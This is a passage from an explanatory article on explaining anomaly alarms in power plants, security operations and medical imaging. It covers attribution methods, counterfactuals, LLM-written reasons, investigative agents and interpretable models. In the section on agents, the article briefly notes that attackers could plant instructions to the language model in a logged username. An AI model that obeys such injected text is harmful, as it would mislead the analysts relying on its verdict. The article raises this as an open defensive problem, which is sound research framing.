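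*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues) describes a dashboard that uses this method for a 900-megawatt unit of the coal-fired power station at Boxberg, Germany. An operator picks a section of the plant, such as the equipment that grinds the coal, and selects an anomaly. A ring-shaped chart then shows how much each sensor contributed. The chart is meant to help the control room decide where to send someone to look, and operators who tried the dashboard rated it the most helpful of the dashboard's explanations.

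These shares break down the error that the detector has already calculated, so they take almost no extra computation. Unlike Shapley values, they don't estimate what the anomaly score would have been with a healthy bearing temperature. Because the network uses the other readings to help reconstruct each one, a faulty sensor can also distort the reconstruction of several healthy ones. The sensor with the largest share is a sensible place to start looking, but it may not be where the fault began.

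### Scores for images

An X-ray has far too many pixels for anyone to try every combination, and a single pixel means little by itself. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, name LIME and SHAP among the methods in use, along with some designed for images. The most direct image method is *occlusion*, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to check whether a model was recognising an object or just its surroundings. The program covers part of the image with a grey square, runs the model, moves the square and repeats. The score for each position is the drop in the output:

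$$\text{score}(p) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ covered})$$

For the pump, this calculation would reset one reading at a time and give scores of 0.50 and 0.30. Occlusion therefore counts the shared part twice when two regions reinforce each other. It undercounts the regions when either one alone would be enough to produce the output. If an X-ray shows two obvious nodules, covering one may hardly change the output because the other is still visible, so both can get low scores.

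Other methods look inside the network and use *gradients*. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. It can miss important pixels, because small changes may not affect an output that is already near its maximum. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though increasing the input from 0 is what raised the output to 1.

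Their solution, *integrated gradients*, starts from a neutral image, usually a black one, and gradually turns it into the real image. The program measures the gradients all along the way, so it also picks up the stretch where the output was still climbing. The score for pixel *i* is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the network's output, *x* is the real image, *x′* is the black image and α is how far the change has progressed. The integral is the pixel's average gradient on the way, and the term in front is how much the pixel's brightness changed. The scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. Between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, and a developer can check the sum and add steps if necessary.

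Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two readings, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients raises both readings in proportion, so the first is always smaller and gets all the credit. Shapley values give each reading half, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

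"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" demonstrates integrated gradients on a network that grades eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on what appeared to be lesions, with positive scores around the edges and negative scores inside, which suggests that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries. The paper proposes that eye specialists could use such pictures when deciding borderline grades, but it does not test whether this helps. The method scores each pixel based on its change from a black starting image, so a pixel that is black in the real image must score zero. This could be a problem for X-rays of a collapsed lung, which appears as an unusually dark area, because the pixels a radiologist would point to could score close to zero.

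*Grad-CAM* works with larger regions. Many image models are convolutional networks, which scan the picture for patterns in a series of layers. The last of these layers produces a set of maps, each showing where in the image one kind of pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use gradients to work out how much each map matters to a particular finding, and then add up the maps:

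$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

$A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, *y* is the network's score for the finding, and *Z* is the number of cells in a map. The weight $w_k$ is therefore the average gradient over the map, and $L_{ij}$ is the brightness of a cell in the heatmap. If there are two maps, with weights of 2 and −1, a cell with values of 0.5 and 0.2 gets a brightness of 0.8. A cell with values of 0.1 and 0.9 comes to −0.7, which the method changes to zero. The program then stretches the result to cover the original image.

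The maps in two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues examined had only 14 rows and 14 columns. On a chest X-ray 43 centimetres wide, each cell would be about three centimetres across, as wide as the largest lung nodules. So a smooth highlighted area on the screen can look much more precise than the calculation behind it.

Grad-CAM depends on convolutional maps, which many newer models, known as transformers, lack. Transformers calculate "attention weights" between parts of the input, but a heatmap of these weights alone is a poor guide to what mattered. Sarpong and Commey describe research showing that quite different weights can lead to nearly the same output. Developers can instead trace the output score back through all of the transformer's layers.

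### What a bright area means

A bright area on an occlusion map marks where covering the image lowered the model's output, while on a Grad-CAM map it marks where the network found patterns that tend to raise the score for a particular finding. Both maps reflect how the model responds to the image. A bright area does not mean that disease is present there, and it does not give the probability that the alarm is correct.

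Areas that a heatmap doesn't highlight are not necessarily normal. A heatmap for "nodule" isn't meant to highlight a broken rib, and Grad-CAM also removes any evidence against the finding by setting negative values to zero. Colours can be hard to compare between patients because display software often rescales them so that the highest score in each image appears red, which can make a low-confidence alarm look as vivid as a high-confidence one.

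### Security alarms and computing time

Security analysts mostly work with tables of alarm data, so the methods for sensors suit them better than the methods for images. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) used 60 days of real alarms from the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. They trained a neural network to sort groups of alarms into "important" and "irrelevant", then scored its inputs with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for a given input with its activity for a reference input, then traces the differences back through the network in a single pass to score each input.

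The SOC's analysts named the five inputs they considered most useful for judging an alarm. These included which detection rule had gone off, how many times a day it usually goes off, and how closely the alarm resembled others. Kalakoti and colleagues found that the techniques' scores largely agreed with the analysts' list. For an individual alarm, an analyst could see from the scores that the network had rated it important mainly because the rule rarely goes off. The network was a research model tested on past alarms, and the analysts did not use the scores in their daily work.

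The techniques vary enormously in how much computing they need.

| Technique | What it needs from the model | Work for one explanation | What the scores sum to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | Thousands of runs | Roughly the change in output |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | One or more runs per sampled combination | The change in output |
| Tree SHAP | The trees themselves | One pass through each tree | The change in output |
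| Autoencoder errors | The reconstruction | Almost none beyond detection | The anomaly score |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One run per position of the square | No fixed total |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | The change in output, approximately |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and internal maps | One run forward and part of one back | No fixed total |

On a laptop in 2016, LIME took just under three seconds to explain an output from a model with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. At three seconds each, it would take 20 hours to explain the 24,000 alarms that the Illinois SOC received on its quietest days, and more than four and a half days to explain the 134,000 on its busiest. A team that wants a score attached to every raw alarm needs something like Tree SHAP, or many more computers. But if only around 100 alarms a day reach a person,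 LIME could explain all of them in five minutes.

LIME took much longer on images, about ten minutes each for a large network of the time. That would be far too slow for a radiologist who requests a heatmap while looking at the X-ray, and Grad-CAM has a big advantage there because it needs only a single run. Where X-rays wait more than a day for a report, as they did in the English trial, the hospital could calculate the heatmaps in advance, and even a slow method might finish in time.

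## How do similar cases, counterfactuals and written reasons explain an alarm?

Feature scores show an engineer which readings raised an alarm. Similar past cases can show what caused the last alarm like it, and a counterfactual explanation can show how different the readings would have to be for the alarm to stop. Language models can also put reasons into words, but how much a reader can check depends on where the reasons come from.

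### Similar cases

When an operator selects an anomaly on the dashboard for the Boxberg power station, the program highlights similar past anomalies. Dix and colleagues give the example of an alarm that looks like one from two weeks earlier, when a worker inspected the equipment and found a clogged mill. The operator would then check for another clog first.

Past outcomes can also help an operator judge whether an alarm is real. If nine of the ten most similar alarms turned out to be harmless, the operator has a reason to doubt the new one. Feature scores cannot provide this evidence because they come from the model, not from people's investigations. The Boxberg operators said that showing similar cases would help most where someone had already investigated the earlier event. A new kind of fault has no useful precedent, but the program will still return the closest cases it has. *Natural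 Example-Based Explainability* (2023) points out that these may not be close when data are sparse.

To compare cases, a program describes each one as a list of numbers. These can be the raw readings or the model's *internal representation*, the values that a neural network calculates on the way to its output. The Boxberg program uses each sensor's reconstruction error, which gives every anomaly a kind of fingerprint. The developer also has to choose a rule for comparing two lists. One option is the straight-line distance between them, and another is cosine similarity:

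$$\cos(x,z) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(z)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(z)\rVert}$$

Here φ(*x*) is the list of numbers for case *x*. Cosine similarity compares the pattern of the numbers and ignores their overall size. Suppose a new mill alarm has errors of 6 for motor current, 3 for bearing temperature and 1 for air flow, and the archive holds two past alarms.

| Past alarm | Errors | Straight-line distance | Cosine similarity |
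|---|---|---|---|
| Clogged mill | 12, 6, 2 | 6.8 | 1.00 |
| Faulty air-flow sensor | 5, 1, 4 | 3.7 | 0.84 |

The faulty sensor is the closer match by distance, but the clogged mill is closer by cosine similarity because it shows the same pattern as the alarm at twice the strength. The developer's choice of measure would therefore affect where the operator starts looking.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested many ways of measuring how similar two cases are. Distance between raw inputs failed their most basic test. This measure picks the same "similar cases" for a trained model and for one with random settings, so it reveals nothing about the model. They also checked how often the closest case belonged to the class the model had predicted. This happened about 62% of the time for straight-line distance on raw inputs and 88% for the same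 distance on the network's last internal layer. The best method, at over 99%, treats two cases as similar if they would change the model's settings in the same direction during training.

Using the internal representation also carries a risk, because the model may group cases by something irrelevant. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined models that represent images of tissue. In all but one, coming from the same hospital affected how close two images were more than showing the same type of cancer, at least among the nearest 200 neighbours. The "similar tumours" that such a model shows a pathologist might have little more in common than the way one laboratory prepared the slides.

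A program that retrieves similar cases can help by showing what made them match. *CheXtriev* (2026) describes a system that finds past chest X-rays by cosine similarity, then covers one anatomical region of the retrieved image at a time and measures how far the similarity falls. If covering the heart lowers the similarity most, a radiologist worried about a lung nodule can disregard the match.

In some systems, past cases also contribute to the prediction. *MKG-CARE* (Xu and Liu, 2026) weights each retrieved case by its estimated reliability before using it in a diagnosis. Prototype networks compare the input with typical examples as part of making a prediction, so they are closer to interpretable models than to post-hoc explanations.

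### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) sets this out as a search for the cheapest alternative case that the model classifies differently. Adding a limit to changes that are possible gives

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x' \in F(x)} d(x, x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

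The model's output *h* is 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm, *x* is the actual case, and *x′* is an alternative. *F*(*x*) is the set of alternatives that could occur, and *d* measures the size of the change from *x* to *x′*.

For example, suppose a network detector adds one point for every 10 failed logins in an hour and one for every 5 machines that a computer contacts. It raises an alarm above 10 points. A computer with 80 failed logins that contacts 20 machines scores 8 + 4 = 12. If it had only 60 failed logins, or contacted only 10 machines, the score would be 10 and there would be no alarm.

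If *d* adds up the changes in the raw counts, the counterfactual is 10 fewer machines contacted, because the alternative requires 20 fewer failed logins. But failed logins might normally vary by about 20 from hour to hour, and machines contacted by only 5. If *d* divides each change by its normal variation, the login change is 1 and the machine change is 2, so the explanation becomes "with 60 failed logins instead of 80, there would have been no alarm".

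An analyst learns from this explanation how far the case is past the threshold and which behaviour put it there. A computer with 60 failed logins may still be unsafe. An attacker who saw the explanation could also guess passwords more slowly to avoid detection.

Real detectors have too many inputs for anyone to find a counterfactual by hand, so programs search for an alternative that the model classifies as benign, while penalising distance from the original. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2025) compares several search methods. On one dataset with 34 inputs per connection, the methods that nearly always succeeded changed between 18 and 34 inputs on average, which an analyst could hardly read as a small change. On another dataset, one method changed fewer than 4 of 49 inputs but took about 36 seconds.

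A short counterfactual can help an analyst decide what to check. *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), which covers attacks on networked medical devices, gives an example for a ransomware alarm. The counterfactual changes 5 of 16 inputs, including one from a half-open connection to a completed one. Ransomware often leaves connections half-open as it scans for targets, so an analyst can look for other signs of scanning.

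### When the change is impossible

A counterfactual search that relies only on the model can propose impossible cases. Galwaduge and Samarabandu list five alternatives for a real attack that sent two packets of 581 bytes in three microseconds. The detector still classified two of them as attacks. One that it classified as benign had a single packet and a maximum packet length of zero, but a total of 77,926 bytes. No network could produce that traffic, so an analyst cannot look for it or configure a firewall to allow it.

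Some patient inputs cannot change, and others can change in only one direction. Nobody can act on the statement "The alarm would stop if the patient were 20 years younger", even if it is true of the model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) allows only feasible actions, which rules out changing fixed characteristics and limits changes to others, such as age.

A harder problem is that changing one input usually changes others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) shows that the nearest counterfactual may not be achievable when the inputs affect each other. A worn bearing might make a pump both hot and noisy. A counterfactual that lowers only the temperature describes a cool pump with a worn bearing. An engineer who took it as advice could silence the alarm by cooling the pump without fixing the bearing.

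Medical counterfactuals can be misread in the same way. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a pilot study that gave ten clinicians statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". This reads like a drug trial result, but unless the developers have modelled cause and effect, it means only that the model predicts a lower risk when a lower cholesterol value is entered.

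Developers can hold some inputs fixed and forbid known impossible combinations. To go further, they need a model of how the patient's body or the machine works, and building one is much more work than training a detector.

### Expected and actual sensor curves

As a simpler alternative, the Boxberg dashboard plots each sensor's actual readings in blue and the autoencoder's reconstruction, which approximates normal behaviour, in red. Most of the five operators interviewed rated this "absolutely helpful". Their existing screens don't show a sensor's normal limits beside its readings, and looking them up takes several steps.

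Dix and colleagues compare the red curve to a counterfactual, but note that a counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would stop the alarm, whereas the reconstruction is a by-product of detection. In the network example, the counterfactual was 60 failed logins, which shows where the alarm threshold lies, but a model of normal behaviour might predict 3, a typical count. Replacing the blue curve with the red one is also not guaranteed to stop the alarm.

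A method called ARCANA falls between the two. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applies it to equipment that delivers heat to buildings. The program looks for a correction *b* to the readings *x* that minimises

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\big\lVert (x+b) - \text{AE}(x+b) \big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert b \rVert_1$$

AE is the autoencoder. The first term is small when the corrected readings look normal, and the second is small when the correction is small and affects few sensors. The study sets α, which balances the two terms, to 0.8. Unlike plain reconstruction errors, this method can often avoid flagging healthy sensors when another is faulty, because correcting the faulty reading makes the others fit again. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024) reports that in wind turbines ARCANA identified relevant sensors that the reconstruction errors had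 missed.

In one heating case, a customer had no hot water because someone had left a controller in night mode. ARCANA gave the highest rank to the controller's temperature setting, which had dropped to 10°C, and so pointed directly to the cause. In another case, a pump that filled a hot-water tank was failing. ARCANA gave 55% of the weight to the temperature at the top of the tank and 15% to a valve setting. Both were effects of the fault, since the tank was not filling properly and the controller was probably opening the valve to compensate. An engineer would still have to trace these effects back to the pump.

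### Three kinds of written reasons

A language model can write a fluent paragraph about any alarm, but the information it had determines what the reader can check.

| Design | What the language model works from | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten scores | Scores or a diagnosis that another program calculated | Whether the text matches the calculation |
| Rationale for a decision | The case and a decision already made | Whether the stated facts are true, but not whether they led to the decision |
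| Record-gathering agent | Records that the agent has searched for | Whether the records exist and support the conclusion |

### Rewriting scores as prose

Raw scores can be nearly unreadable. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a fraud detector that originally showed analysts lines such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34". A language model now turns this into a remark about a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's usual level. Analysts said the text helped them form a first hypothesis faster. They could check the text against the score as long as the screen still showed both.

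Written explanations can also draw on calculations other than feature scores. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, combines GPT-4 with a diagnostic program called PRO-AID. PRO-AID uses physics equations that should balance when everything works, such as one relating the heat entering a component to the heat leaving it. A faulty sensor unbalances a particular set of equations, and PRO-AID identifies the fault from that pattern.

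In a test on a liquid-sodium facility, staff added 10°C to one temperature sensor's output. About a minute later, five checks failed, and PRO-AID identified the sensor. GPT-4 then named the fault, listed the failed checks and explained that other faults would have caused a different set of checks to fail. An engineer could compare each statement with PRO-AID's output.

The same system also lets GPT-4 interpret a sensor's statistics itself, with less convincing results. For a healthy sensor, GPT-4 wrote that the readings were "becoming less consistent over time", then concluded that the sensor was "operating normally". The conclusion was correct, but the reasons given suggested a problem. The text included no calculated diagnosis of that sensor for an engineer to compare with GPT-4's interpretation.

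*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alarms from a *provenance-based* intrusion detector, which records how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect each other. The detector predicts each action from what came before and treats surprising actions as suspicious. PROVEX identifies which of these links the detector relied on and produces a readable report. In one test attack, the most important link was a web server starting a command shell. Removing that link cut the anomaly score by 78% and stopped the alarm.

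Each link corresponds to a logged event, so an analyst can confirm that the web server started a shell, but this doesn't establish that the activity was malicious. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that PROVEX also gave reasons for false alarms, such as one caused by rare but harmless maintenance. They have not formally tested the reports with analysts.

Adding background to a written explanation can make it unclear which parts explain the model's prediction. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the SHAP scores for a heart-failure patient's risk of death, along with the doctors' notes, which the risk model never used. A sentence drawn from the notes could be true and useful to a doctor but describe something that had no effect on the predicted risk. For readers to check the explanation, the system would need to mark which statements came from the scores.

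### Writing a reason after the decision

Some systems use a language model to make the diagnosis and justify it in one answer. *Onnes* (2026) simulates faults in the refrigerators that cool quantum computers. Under one of its prompts, the language model must state whether there is a fault, then which kind, then a reason. Language models generate text in order, so the model has already written its verdict when it starts on the reason.

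An engineer can still check the facts in a written reason against the sensor readings, such as whether two temperatures rose together while the flow stayed constant. But the readings will not show whether this pattern produced the verdict, or whether the model would have given a different reason for the same verdict. Testing that requires experiments on the model.

### Agents that gather records

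An *agent* is a language model that can use other software, such as a log search. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built one for alarms labelled only "Suspicious behaviour". The language model chooses from a set of ready-made database searches, can write one of its own, and picks keywords to look for in text logs. A second call to the model summarises the results, and a third either gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round of searches.

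Four small, inexpensive models each ran 100 times on records of a real attack staged for research. With only the alarm and an overview of the logs, no model ever called the attack malicious. With the searches, the models did so in 81% to 100% of runs. On records from a quiet period, they wrongly reported an attack in only 2 of 400 runs, although one model answered "uncertain" every time. All the runs used the same attack and the same quiet period, so the experiment shows how much the records matter but provides little evidence about accuracy on other attacks.

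One of the agent's reasons was that the logs contained 286 failed logins for a user called "daryl", all from the address 127.0.0.1. An analyst can repeat the search and count them. The analyst might also notice that 127.0.0.1 is the address a computer uses for itself, and ask which program on the server was making the attempts. A reason this specific helps the analyst investigate further, even if the verdict is wrong.

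Medical agents can cite published evidence as well as patient records. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) describes DeepRare, which uses more than 40 tools to suggest diagnoses for rare diseases. According to Lifespan.io's *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*, reviewers judged 95.4% of DeepRare's references reliable and relevant. A doctor can read the references, but a sound paper about a disease does not prove that the patient has it.

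An agent's report usually mixes records with the model's own commentary. *LEGION* (2026) tests security agents, including one that alternates between a "Thought", an "Action" such as a search, and an "Observation" containing the result. An analyst can verify the observations. The thoughts are written reasons, which may not accurately describe how the model reached its verdict even when the observations are correct. Readers may still find the combination persuasive. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians preferred the reasoning of a tool-using model to that of a version without tools in 84% of 315 cases. This result measures their trust and does not show whether they made better decisions.

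Missing evidence is harder to spot than false evidence. In Eilertsen and colleagues' system, the call that gives the verdict receives only the summary, so anything the summary leaves out cannot affect the result. An analyst who checks every record in the report would still have to go back to the logs to discover the omission. Attackers can also influence what the agent reads, for example by putting instructions to the language model in a username that gets logged. Eilertsen and colleagues list such manipulation among the problems they have yet to address.

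## Can the model itself be made understandable?

With an interpretable model, the operator can read the actual calculation, whereas a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. But it is hard to make an interpretable model that is both accurate enough to be useful and small enough to read.

### Points, rules and trees

A points table is probably the easiest kind of model to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives one point each for two or more past arrests, five or more past arrests, any arrest under a local ordinance, and an age of 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A 20-year-old with three past arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, which the table converts to a risk of 73%. A 30-year-old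 with the same record scores 1, for a risk of 50%. Doctors have written hundreds of similar tables by hand, but an algorithm chose the items and points in this one from data.

In a *rule list*, the reader goes down the rules until one applies. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had similar error rates to COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 inputs. The program that found them looks for the list that minimises

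$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods add conditions one at a time and can end up with 200 when five would be enough.

A *decision tree* is similar, except that each answer leads to a different next question. Developers can also fit a small tree to imitate a black-box model, but that tree is a post-hoc explanation.

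Readable rules can still raise a lot of useless alarms, as they did at the Illinois SOC.

### Reading a curve

A *generalised additive model* (GAM) has a separate curve for each input and adds up their heights. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the height of curve *j* at this patient's value. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

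Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model of this kind on records from 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The baseline corresponds to a risk of about 10%. The curve for age then raises or lowers it:

| Age | Height of the curve | Risk if every other curve is at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 7.8% |
| 70 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 82 | +0.20 | 12.0% |
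| 86 | +0.35 | 13.6% |

The curve also has a small jump at age 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's health insurance or how soon they see a doctor. The dip after 100 is probably noise, because so few patients were that old. The heart-rate curve revealed that the data had no patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because the hospitals had recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

A plain GAM can miss how inputs reinforce each other. The pump model described earlier put the risk at 10% for a healthy pump, 40% with only the actual vibration and 20% with only the actual temperature. Curves that match those three figures have heights of 1.79 and 0.81, which together give a risk of 60%, but the pump model gave 70% for both readings. A term for the pair, which a person can read as a coloured grid, would supply the missing 0.44. Caruana and colleagues' model had ten such terms and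 46 single curves.

### The asthma pattern

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project to predict each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a simpler system trained on the same data produced the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

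According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, so hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

If a hospital had used the rule for triage, asthma would have counted as a reason to send a patient home. Asthmatic patients would have lost the intensive care that made their risk look low, and some would probably have died. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received that care too.

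The researchers never tested the neural networks in a clinical trial. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem but could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, a less accurate model with one visible weight per input, and could change the weight for asthma directly.

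Two decades later, the asthma pattern appeared in Caruana and colleagues' GAM as a single term, which an expert could delete or redraw. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, possibly for the same reason. Whether such a term needs fixing depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the original model suitable for a health insurer, which wants to know what happens to patients under normal care.

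The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous fault. But the model only linked asthma to lower risk, and the doctors had to work out why. They were also lucky that the pattern looked absurd. Readers could easily overlook an equally harmful curve that sloped in the expected direction.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions partly because post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, a hospital could use it and discard the model. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. This argument is strong against LIME, which builds a simplified stand-in for the model, but weaker against counterfactuals, since a statement like "with 60 failed logins there would have been no alarm" can be exactly true of a detector.

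Rudin would object that a true explanation can leave out too much. In one example, a heatmap of the evidence that a photograph shows a husky looks almost the same as a heatmap of the evidence that it shows a flute.

Black-box models also make it hard for people to add what they know. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. Similarly, an engineer who knows that someone switched a pump off will find it hard to take that into account if the model doesn't show how it used the readings. Complicated models also give people more chances to enter something wrongly. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

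These advantages might not justify using an interpretable model if it missed more cancers. Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved performance much more by reading the models to find mistakes in the data, then fixing them.

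Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. London's worry about giving up correct diagnoses wouldn't apply, because the rule requires equal accuracy. A weaker proposal would require sellers of black-box models to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expert time to build and can be less profitable to sell.

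### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

The pneumonia results support Rudin. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen harmless one. The GAM with pairs scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a black-box model that combines many decision trees. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared newer GAMs with black-box models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off.

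Billa and colleagues also tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. *Explainable boosting machines* (EBMs), a modern type of GAM, were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, as most alarms do. A plant therefore can't rely on a general ranking to choose an interpretable model.

Very simple models are riskier. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression with XGBoost on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression scored 0.701 to XGBoost's 0.716 on one dataset, but 0.358 to 0.974 on another.

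The strongest evidence against Rudin comes from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The ratings below come from *TabAbax* (2026), and the win rates are calculated from them.

| Model | Readable? | Elo | Expected to beat the EBM | How much lower the best model's error was, on average |
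|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, pretrained on other data | No | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned trees | No | 1,410 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | No | 1,209 | 44% | 20.8% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes, if small | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

A tuned EBM does slightly better than a popular black-box model with default settings, so choosing a black box does not guarantee better accuracy. But the gap between EBMs and the best models is large and growing. In *TabArena* (2025), the top model's rating implied that it would beat the EBM about 83% of the time. For an EBM with an AUC of 0.90, a 20.6% lower error (1 − AUC) would mean an AUC of about 0.92.

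Rudin's claim therefore looks weaker now than it did in 2018, although benchmarks with fixed datasets do not measure the benefit of finding and fixing bad data. The loss varies so much between datasets that an organisation should train both kinds of model on its own records and compare their missed cases and false alarms.

### Too large to read

Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It almost exactly matched the best black-box model they tested, but it had 4,456 terms. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take 37 hours.

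A doctor can still sort the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the largest contributions came from 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year. These contributions are part of the model's actual calculation, unlike the scores from a post-hoc method. However, the six largest account for less than a third of the patient's net rise above the baseline, so a doctor who read only those would have an accurate but very incomplete explanation of the prediction.

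### When the inputs mean nothing to a person

All these models are understandable only if the reader understands their inputs. A rule such as "raise an alarm if pixel 48,213 is brighter than 0.6" is completely transparent but useless to a radiologist. The same goes for rules about individual bytes in raw network traffic. Security teams can first calculate readable inputs, such as failed logins per hour, but the detector then misses any attack that those inputs don't reflect.

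Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains for images, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into the networks. One way is a prototype network, which scores an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples. If part of an X-ray has a similarity of 0.9 to a typical example of cancer, and that example has a weight of 2, the match adds 1.8 to the cancer score. The radiologist can see both image parts but may not know whether the network matched their shape, their texture or something about the scanner.

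A *concept bottleneck model* uses findings that already have names. One part of the model, *g*, estimates the findings from the image *x*, and another, *f*, predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

*Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* points out that a concept bottleneck model can show whether it reacted to a nodule's spikes, irregular margin or texture, which a heatmap cannot do. To provide this detail, the developer needs experts to label these findings in the training images as well as the diagnosis.

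### Correcting a finding

A doctor who disagrees with a finding can change it, and the model recalculates the diagnosis. Suppose a model for lung nodules adds up three findings, using the weights below, and converts the total to a risk, as a GAM does. The radiologist sees that the "spiky edge" is a blood vessel crossing the nodule and sets that finding to zero.

| Finding | Weight | Model's estimate | Contribution | After the correction |
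|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky edge | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Uneven texture | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Calcium deposits | −2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Baseline | | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
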